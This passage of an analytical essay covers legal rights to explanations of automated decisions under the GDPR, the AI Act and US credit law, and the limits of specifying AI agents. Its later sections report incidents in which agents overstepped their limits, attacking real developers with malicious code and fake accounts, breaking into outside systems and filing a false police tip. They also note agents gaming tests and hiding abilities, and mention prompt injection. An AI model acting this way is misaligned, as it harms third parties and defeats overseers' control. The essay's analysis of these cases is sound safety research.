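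That court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the company's answer.

The CJEU held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The company must give this explanation briefly and in plain language. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because an ordinary person could not understand them. The judges added that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining.

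They also suggested that it might be enough for a company to tell someone how far different data about her would have led to a different result. If the actual check on CK differed from the one the company had described to her, the company had to explain the difference.

### Could an opaque network meet this standard?

At first sight, a neural network could not meet this requirement. It has no principles that anybody can write down in plain language, and the word "actually" seems to rule out a plausible account of what it might have done.

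A bank can follow the suggestion about different data without knowing how its network reaches decisions. To find out whether Anna would have got her loan with smaller debts, it can change the debt figure and run the network again. The result of this black-box test is a fact about the network rather than an approximation.

In the earlier example, Anna needed to pay off £2,500 of her £20,000 debt according to a straight-line explanation, but that would not have been enough. The bank could find the right figure, about £2,700, by running the system repeatedly with different debts. If a smaller debt never counts against an applicant, the bank could find the figure to the nearest £100 in eight runs by halving the range each time.

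Anna would learn that she would have got the loan with smaller debts. That is more than she would learn from a specification, which is only that debt is a factor in the network's decisions, but much less than an account of the network's reasoning. She could then argue that her debts had paid for a course that will raise her income.

The bank still has to choose which changes to mention. Anna would also have succeeded if she had earned £5,000 more, or if she had earned £2,000 more and paid off £1,600. Perhaps she would also have succeeded at a different address. If so, a bank that mentioned the debt but not the address would be telling the truth while hiding the fact she most needed. The judges said only that the Austrian court could find such information sufficient in a case like CK's, so a bank should not assume that one well-chosen example will satisfy every court.

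The method works badly for a mole classifier. An EU hospital that discharged patients on the program's result alone would probably be making automated decisions about them. Because a photograph of a mole is health data, the hospital would also need each patient's explicit consent or a law based on a substantial public interest. It could easily tell a patient that the program had used only her photograph, but it could not usefully tell her what changes to the photograph would have produced a different label, since a list of altered pixels would mean nothing to her. A lawful explanation may therefore be easier to give for a loan decision than for a mole classification, although Robbins thinks that only the loan decision needs reasons.

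### Trade secrets

A company can't refuse an explanation merely by calling the information secret. If it believes that an answer would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied people access whenever a trade secret was at stake, but the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule.

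This solves the problem of secrecy better than the problem of opacity. Officials who received a credit agency's secret scorecard could read it and check what the agency had told the customer. If they received a neural network's weights instead, they would know no more than the bank does about why the network refused Anna. But they could run the network and check whether paying off £2,700 would have changed the decision.

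These rules may change because the EU is revising the GDPR. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a study by European Trade Union Institute researchers, who think the original proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights.

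### The AI Act's two explanations

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider of a high-risk system and its deployer, the organisation that uses it. Under Article 13, the provider must design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the intended purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, the input data and the results for particular groups.

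Most of what Article 13 requires is a specification with test results. It also mentions information that helps to explain the output, but only "where applicable". A provider whose network cannot supply such information could argue that the requirement does not apply.

Article 86 then obliges the deployer to give the person affected, if she asks, a clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken", as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must consider that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it covers a loan officer's decision based on a program's score.

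A system's role is its place in the procedure, which can be described without understanding how the system works inside. Anna's bank could say that a program scored her application at 412, that the bank automatically approves scores above 450, and that an officer who can see the score decides the rest.

The "main elements of the decision" are harder. If the officer refused Anna because of her debts, the bank can say so. If the officer simply followed the score, then the score is the main element, and the wording does not settle whether the bank has to explain what produced it. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that an explanation should enable people to recognise a violation of their rights, and that it should include the system's purpose and the specific data used. That information would help Anna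 if the bank had used the wrong income, but it would not tell her how the network had used a correct figure.

The deployer may also lack the information it needs. A bank that bought its network can pass on only what the provider gave it, and Article 13 does not guarantee reasons for individual outputs. A careful bank would therefore insist on a purchase contract that lets it rerun old applications with different data.

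Whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 yet is unclear. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, including those that determine which systems count as high-risk, but did not change Article 86. A bank could therefore argue that nobody can use the right before December 2027. Even then, the Act will not cover a private bank's older system unless its design changes significantly. The GDPR still applies in the meantime.

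### Specific reasons under American credit law

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, they must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. They can't merely cite internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. This means they can't simply name the score as the main element of the decision, an answer that Article 86 might allow.

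The reasons a lender gives must be the ones that actually counted, but they can be very short. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, the lender need not say how or why a factor hurt the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, without adding that the residence was too short. The lender also doesn't have to show that the factor makes sense. If the age of a car counted heavily against an applicant, the lender must name it even if its connection with repayment is obscure.

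The commentary describes two ways to find the main reasons for a decision in a scoring system that awards points for each factor. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants.

| Factor | Anna's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
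|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 18 | 20 | 2 | 24 | 6 |
| Debts | 5 | 16 | 11 | 13 | 8 |
| Savings | 9 | 13 | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| Years at address | 14 | 12 | None | 11 | None |

If the bank names two reasons, the first method gives debts and savings, while the second gives debts and income. So the "actual" reasons depend partly on the comparison, even when anyone can read the whole model. A neural network is harder still to explain because it has no separate points for each factor. The effect of Anna's debts depends on her income, so the bank needs another method, such as SHAP, to divide the result between them.

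The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer lending, took the view in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. A second circular, 2023-03, warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason on a sample form if it was not the real one.

The CFPB withdrew both documents on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 withdrawn that day, and the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final.

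A circular explains how a regulator reads the law, so withdrawing it doesn't repeal the Act or Regulation B. Applicants like Anna can still sue under them if a lender can't give a true reason, though the lender has less reason to fear action by the bureau.

Some states go further. Minnesota's Consumer Data Privacy Act, in force since July 2025, covers profiling that contributes to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as decisions on housing. A consumer can question the result and learn the reason for it. If feasible, the company must also tell her what she could have done to get a different decision and what she could do to get one in future. She can review her data and, if the decision relied on a mistake in it, have the company correct the data and reconsider the decision.

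This is close to what the CJEU suggested, and again the company could find much of the answer by rerunning the network. But the law exempts banks, so it would not help Anna.

### Three ways to comply

An interpretable model is the safest choice, since the bank can read the reasons off the model that made the decision. It still has to translate them. A formula that satisfies a statistician would fail under the CJEU's ruling if Anna couldn't follow it. A readable model also does not make an automated refusal lawful under Article 22, because the bank must still fit one of the exceptions and let her contest the result. And the reasons may themselves be unlawful. If the model takes points off for living in a certain district, the bank now has written evidence of possible discrimination. (That is a weakness for the bank, but a good thing for Anna.)

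With a post hoc explanation, the bank can keep its opaque model, but it risks giving false reasons. European law requires the principles "actually applied" and American law the reasons that actually counted, whereas methods like LIME and SHAP describe an approximation of the model. The 2022 circular warned in a footnote that lenders must be able to validate such approximations, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. The warning has lost its official status, but an applicant's lawyer could make the same argument from the Act itself.

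Rerunning the network avoids the approximation, but the bank then has to keep the exact version it used to refuse Anna, along with the data that version used. If the bank retrains the network every month and Anna asks in the fourth month, the current version may give a different answer about her debts.

The remaining option, which Buijsman recommends, is to have a person make the decision for reasons that do not depend on the opaque output. But the person may be less independent than the bank believes. If she nearly always follows the score, the score counts as the decision under the SCHUFA ruling. If the score swayed her, her stated reasons may also be incomplete under American law, even if she thinks it didn't.

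The bank could test this by hiding the score from officers in a random half of cases. Suppose they refuse 62% of applicants when they see the score and 41% when they don't. Then about a third of the refusals made with the score visible (21 ÷ 62) would not have happened without it, and the bank could not honestly leave the score out of its explanations. The simplest remedy is to hide the score in every case that an officer decides. Officers would lose the network's help, but the reasons they gave would be their own.

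### How safety duties and explanation duties combine

Some laws impose both kinds of duty on the same decision. The GDPR's preamble says that an organisation should use appropriate statistical procedures, keep the risk of errors low and prevent discrimination. It also says that the person affected should be able to get an explanation and challenge the result. In SCHUFA's case, German law also required the data behind a score to be demonstrably relevant, by a scientifically recognised method, to the behaviour the score predicts. Even if SCHUFA had fully met that condition, it would still have owed OQ an explanation.

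Conversely, a bad rule can be easy to explain. A bank that refused everyone born in March could accurately explain each refusal, including Anna's, in one sentence, but the rule would be worthless for predicting repayment. Only a comparison with repayment records could show how often the bank's decisions were wrong.

The right to reasons in Article 86 of the AI Act covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, apart from those for critical infrastructure. The list includes credit scoring, hiring, the classification of emergency calls and the triage of emergency patients. A mole classifier would usually be high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it is on the list. Its maker must still show that the remaining risk is acceptable, but a patient whose mole it clears has no right to reasons under Article 86.

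Robbins distinguished moles from loans in much the same way. He would presumably not have put emergency calls on the list, since he accepted a program that returned "true" or "false" for cardiac arrest. If Copenhagen's emergency service had to explain a decision under Article 86, it could describe the program's role quite fully by saying whether the program raised an alert and that a dispatcher decided what to do. To give the main elements of the decision, it would also need the dispatcher's reasons, for example that the caller had said the patient was breathing normally. Those reasons could not be found in the trial results and would not be evidence that the program recognises more cardiac arrests.

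## Can a general-purpose model or agent be specified tightly enough?

In 2019 Robbins wrote that his requirements would "explicitly exclude" general AI, because such a machine would perform many tasks, return many kinds of output and accept unlimited inputs. He did not see this as a drawback, because he thought general AI was "not even on the horizon". He pointed out that robots had only just learned to open doors, and compared debating the ethics of general AI to debating the ethics of eating unicorn meat.

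General-purpose models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT are now ordinary products. They accept almost any text and can reply with almost any text. An agent is such a model with software tools attached, such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs code. It uses the result of each action to choose the next, until it finishes the task or stops without finishing it. Robbins had in mind a machine that outperforms people at almost everything, and people disagree about how close these models are to that. His objection still applies to them because it concerns how many things a machine does, not how well it does them.

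### Function, inputs, boundaries and outputs of an agent

A developer can describe an agent's function only in terms like "carry out the user's instructions", so the real function is whatever the user types. Robbins complained about a mild version of this problem in Amazon's Echo, whose slogan was "just ask". He also imagined a Go program whose function was to stop its opponent from winning, and it did this by messing up the board when it was about to lose. AlphaGo can't do this, but an agent that has to make a failing software test pass may be able to delete the test.

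The inputs include text written by strangers. An agent that reads email may find a sentence that looks like an instruction, and somebody may have put it there on purpose. The agent's own actions also affect what it reads next.

Robbins illustrates boundaries by contrasting a robot vacuum cleaner with a robot that guides blind people around a city. The vacuum cleaner stays on one floor, which its owner can check for hazards beforehand, while the guide robot could encounter anything. An agent with a web browser is more like the guide robot, and its boundaries can change instantly if somebody gives it another password.

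The outputs are as open-ended as the inputs. Robbins noted that people had published lists of what the Echo could do, and had to revise them whenever Amazon updated the software. Nobody could write such a list for an agent that composes its own messages and programs.

The worst-case argument therefore fails for an unrestricted agent. The agent could face any situation, so every output it can produce would have to be harmless, and some are not. The error-rate argument is also doubtful, because an error rate depends on how often each situation arises, and an agent's users determine that. A good record at writing software is weak evidence of how the same agent would handle a tenant's complaint.

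### One model, used in two ways

An organisation can still specify how it uses a model, even if nobody can specify the model itself. Suppose a housing association receives 1,000 tenant messages a day. It could let a general-purpose model handle them as an unrestricted agent, or use the same model only to sort them into five folders.

| | Free agent | Sorter |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Deal with tenants' messages | Choose the folder that a trained clerk would choose |
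| Inputs | Messages, attachments, tenants' records, web pages | The text of one message |
| Boundaries | The email account, the repairs diary, the payment system and the web | No access to anything else |
| Outputs | Replies, bookings, payments, deletions, searches | "Repairs", "rent", "complaints", "emergencies" or "other" |

A few lines of ordinary code can accept the sorter's five permitted words and send the message to a clerk if the model returns anything else. If a message contains an instruction to pay a false invoice, the worst the sorter can do is put it in the wrong folder, whereas the agent might pay the invoice. People can see this without knowing how the model processes the message.

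Some filing mistakes are dangerous. If the sorter files a report of a gas leak under "other" and nobody opens that folder until Monday, someone could die. The association could test the sorter, but to be 95% confident that it misfiles no more than one emergency in 1,000, the association would have to see it file about 3,000 emergencies without a mistake. If 2% of messages are emergencies, this takes 150,000 messages, or five months. It would be easier to have clerks check every folder each hour, or to tell tenants to phone about gas leaks instead of writing.

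The agent has no comparable solution. If it can take 20 kinds of action and a task takes 20 steps, there are 20²⁰ possible sequences, about 10²⁶, before counting the different things it could write at each step. But the association may have wanted a model so that it could book plumbers, which the sorter doesn't do.

Commercial agents fall in between. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes agents that run all the time, each on its own computer. A user chooses which apps a dot can work in and can set rules for it, and a separate check takes place before it acts. Whatever the model does, a dot can't reach an app that the user hasn't connected, provided it has no other way in. The rules and the check are weaker limits, because something has to recognise a forbidden action to stop it. If another model does the checking, the specification needs to give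 that model's error rate too.

Two permissions can also create a risk together that neither creates alone. An agent that can read tenants' records and write to outsiders can leak a medical history, which it couldn't do if it had seen no records or couldn't write to outsiders.

The association could have a clerk approve each action. Suppose the agent proposes 200 actions a day and one in 500 is harmful. The clerk will see a harmful one every two or three days. If she catches 80% of them, one will get through about every 12 days, and she may catch fewer as she gets used to approving. If she approved only payments and deletions, perhaps ten a day, she could check each one carefully. But somebody would have to decide beforehand which actions are serious, and a series of trivial actions can also do harm, as when an agent postpones the same boiler repair six times and leaves a family without heating.

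### Boundaries that people assumed in 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what new models can do, including whether criminals could misuse them. In July 2026 it gave agents cybersecurity exercises, including one where they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a small simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute runs such tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off.

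Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm.

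The exercise relied on the agents to stay inside the simulated network, although they had an open internet connection. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that the institute had not explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, explains that one written limit was a faulty instruction that ruled out the intended solution, so Mythos 5 could hardly succeed within the rules. Robbins's Go program was in a similar position when it messed up the board.

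Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs. Anyone watching would probably have noticed a rate of one in five, but the activity continued from 25 to 28 July, according to the technical report that Willison (2026) quotes. The institute discovered it through unusual data transfers out of its systems.

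Anthropic had already found a different kind of failure in its own testing. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during exercises built by an outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts this mistake with AISI's decision to leave internet access on.

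Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reports a third group of cases, in which Claude used a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its own web-reading tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

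| Incident | Boundary people assumed | Boundary that existed | How they noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's July test | The agents would act only on the simulated network | None between the agents and the open internet | Unusual data transfers, three days after the activity began |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises | A simulation with no internet | None, because of a configuration mistake | A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases; the fourth, from January, came to light in August |
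| Anthropic's October report | Claude would stop when it met a restriction | Restrictions that Claude could get around | Anthropic identified the cases itself, at least one of them late |

In the case that was detected late, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. Searching for such incidents afterwards takes a lot of work. To look for cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan had flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

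These incidents are weak evidence against limiting deployments, since the limits were missing or easy to get around. But they show that specialists can mistake an expectation about how an agent will behave for a limit on what it can do. Telling an agent "you have no internet access" limits it only if the statement is true or the agent acts as though it were, while disconnecting the network cable works however the agent acts. AISI now writes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, which is close to Robbins's view of machines in unforeseen situations.

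The institute no longer gives agents internet access by default in these tests. It is building controls on when agents can reach the internet, and monitoring that should detect and block a misbehaving agent in real time, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). However, testers learn less about what an agent would do with internet access when they test it without that access.

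The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported in October that the European Commission had also questioned Anthropic and OpenAI about how they contain and test their agents. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that formal investigations could begin that month. Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Act does not apply at a stage when agents have already affected real people.

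### Specifying behaviour in prose

AISI later replayed the July scenario and told Mythos 5 that the software maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked as often as before, although it often described attacking as harmful when AISI asked it separately. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they mentioned more often that they were being tested, which makes their better record less reassuring.

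This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to specify an agent by writing down how it should behave. The longest-running attempt to do so at OpenAI is the Model Spec, a public document that the company first released in 2024. It reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises:

- faithfulness to human intent, or helping people pursue what matters to them
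- minimising harm, by respecting firm safety limits and considering foreseeable consequences
- honesty and transparency about what the model knows and does
- human agency, or strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves
- care for the people affected, for social and professional norms, and for reliable work

A "chain of command" ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Users can override defaults but not hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the emphasis on values to the need for good judgement in situations that instructions do not cover.

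That is a sensible aim for a model that constantly meets new situations, since a rigid rule can go badly wrong in an unforeseen case, but it makes the document hard to use as a test. A tester can check whether AlphaGo made a legal move by looking at the board. But suppose the housing association asks an agent to clear a backlog and it deletes 400 messages that look like duplicates. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists considerations for such cases: avoid irreversible actions, keep actions in proportion to the goal, avoid bad surprises, and balance all this against finishing quickly. It presents them as an aid to consistent choices and gives no single mechanical rule. Two reasonable testers could apply them and disagree about whether the deletions were acceptable.

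Disagreement of this kind limits what a test can measure. Suppose a model breaks the Spec in 1% of 10,000 answers, and a grader recognises 95% of violations but also wrongly flags 5% of good answers. The grader will flag 95 + 495 = 590 answers, or 5.9%, and it would flag 5% even if the model never broke the Spec. Most of the flagged answers are the grader's mistakes, so a developer who wanted to show that violations were rarer than one in 1,000 would first need a much better grader.

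Examples could help to settle what the principles mean, but the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the new ones mostly don't. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he complains that many have obvious answers and so don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. He also points out that the five values often conflict. An honest warning may annoy a user who didn't ask for one, and a model that tries to minimise harm by blocking a foolish decision also reduces the user's agency. The Spec is fairly clear that in the second case the model should warn the user and then respect the decision.

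Parts of the document are precise enough to test. One new rule requires GPT to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation. Testers could give the model a task that looks like a simulation and count how often it breaks the rule. The rule addresses situations like the one in Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises, where the instructions described a simulation but the network was real. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since an attack on the wrong target is a direct effect.

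Even a clear rule would set a target without guaranteeing that the model meets it. In March OpenAI acknowledged that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Spec. Training may lag behind the text or teach something inconsistent with it, and training can't cover every situation. A model may also learn a shortcut, like the wolf classifier that relied on snow. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) concludes that people can find out how well the models follow the Spec only by using them.

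OpenAI has published a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible, with a few examples each. It reports that newer models comply better, partly because it judged older models against recent rules. The scenarios can reveal a principle that a model regularly ignores, but there are far too few per statement to show that its error rate is low.

The Spec also lets outsiders tell whether odd behaviour is a fault or what OpenAI intended, and argue with the intention. Kroll wanted records of this sort from every developer. But the Spec describes the model and not the whole product, so a buyer can't learn from it what the model will have access to. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) find in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers around the world now publish similar documents with little independent guidance on how to write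 them, and list eight open problems.

### Specifying what a model cannot do

A developer can try to show that a model is unable to cause the worst harms, instead of describing good behaviour. OpenAI does this through its Preparedness Framework, which sets capability thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The April 2025 version tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

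Below the "High" threshold, a safety case can rest on what the model is unable to do. If a certain attack requires an expert skill and the model can't supply it, nobody has to list the model's inputs or outputs, because none of them would make the attack possible. This is the worst-case argument again, with the level of serious harm *t* set extremely high. It doesn't cover smaller harms, so a model could pass every threshold test and still send a tenant's medical history to the wrong person.

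It is also hard to show that a model can't do something. A model may fail a test because the testers gave it poor instructions or too little time, or because it hid an ability. And an argument based on inability no longer holds once models improve enough. Anthropic releases its general-purpose model Fable 5 with safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, which would be unnecessary if the model couldn't help with one.

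A safety case for a more capable model has to rest on such safeguards, and therefore on their error rates. If a filter stops 99.9% of attempts to misuse a model, about five in 5,000 attempts will succeed. That may be acceptable for minor fraud but not for a weapon, so the developer would need further barriers that don't fail in the same cases as the filter. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, on the advice of an internal group. Article 9 of the AI Act likewise leaves the first judgment of the remaining risk to the developer.

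In its July test, AISI turned off filters and left the internet on to find out the most that the models could do, which is what a capability threshold requires. But the better a test is at revealing a dangerous ability, the more it resembles a dangerous deployment. Capability thresholds therefore can't replace limits on where an agent operates, because testers need those limits before they can measure the agent's abilities.

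### Proof against a model of the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose something more ambitious. They want developers to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety, built from three parts:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which states in mathematics which effects are acceptable
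- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and which others can check

In a simplified form, the verifier has to show that

P(an unacceptable effect | the system, the world model) ≤ *ε*,

where *ε* is a very small number. The proofs about the ACAS Xu networks are a small relative of this, but they covered only the networks' advice. A world model for collision avoidance would add how aircraft move, how pilots respond and how often sensors fail, so the proof could be about collisions and not only about advice.

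The approach has an advantage over the Model Spec because a proof leaves no room for graders to disagree. But the other two parts are hard to write. To use the approach for the housing association's free agent, someone would have to define "harm to a tenant" as a formula and describe mathematically how tenants, plumbers and banks respond to messages. For example, a formula that forbids leaving anyone without heating would forbid turning off even a boiler that leaks gas.

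Mistakes in the world model can greatly weaken the guarantee. Suppose the verifier proves that the risk is at most one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the world model omits something important. If it does, the proof doesn't limit the risk, so the overall guarantee is only about one in 100, however small the proven bound *ε* is.

Defenders can reply that a world model need not be exact, because it can allow for many possibilities, so that a proof holds whichever is true. This works for a sensor whose error lies between two values. It is less promising for people, because a model that allowed tenants to do anything would make it impossible to prove any reply safe. AI systems could also help write the world model and find the proof. A computer can then check the proof, but people would still have to judge whether the formula captures what they mean by harm.

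Dalrymple and colleagues recognise these as major technical challenges and suggest several approaches. The challenges are easiest to meet where the relevant part of the world is small. For the association's sorter, an engineer could already prove that the surrounding code passes on only the five permitted words. But to prove that a clerk will read every report of a gas leak in time, the engineer would need a mathematical model of the clerks' behaviour.
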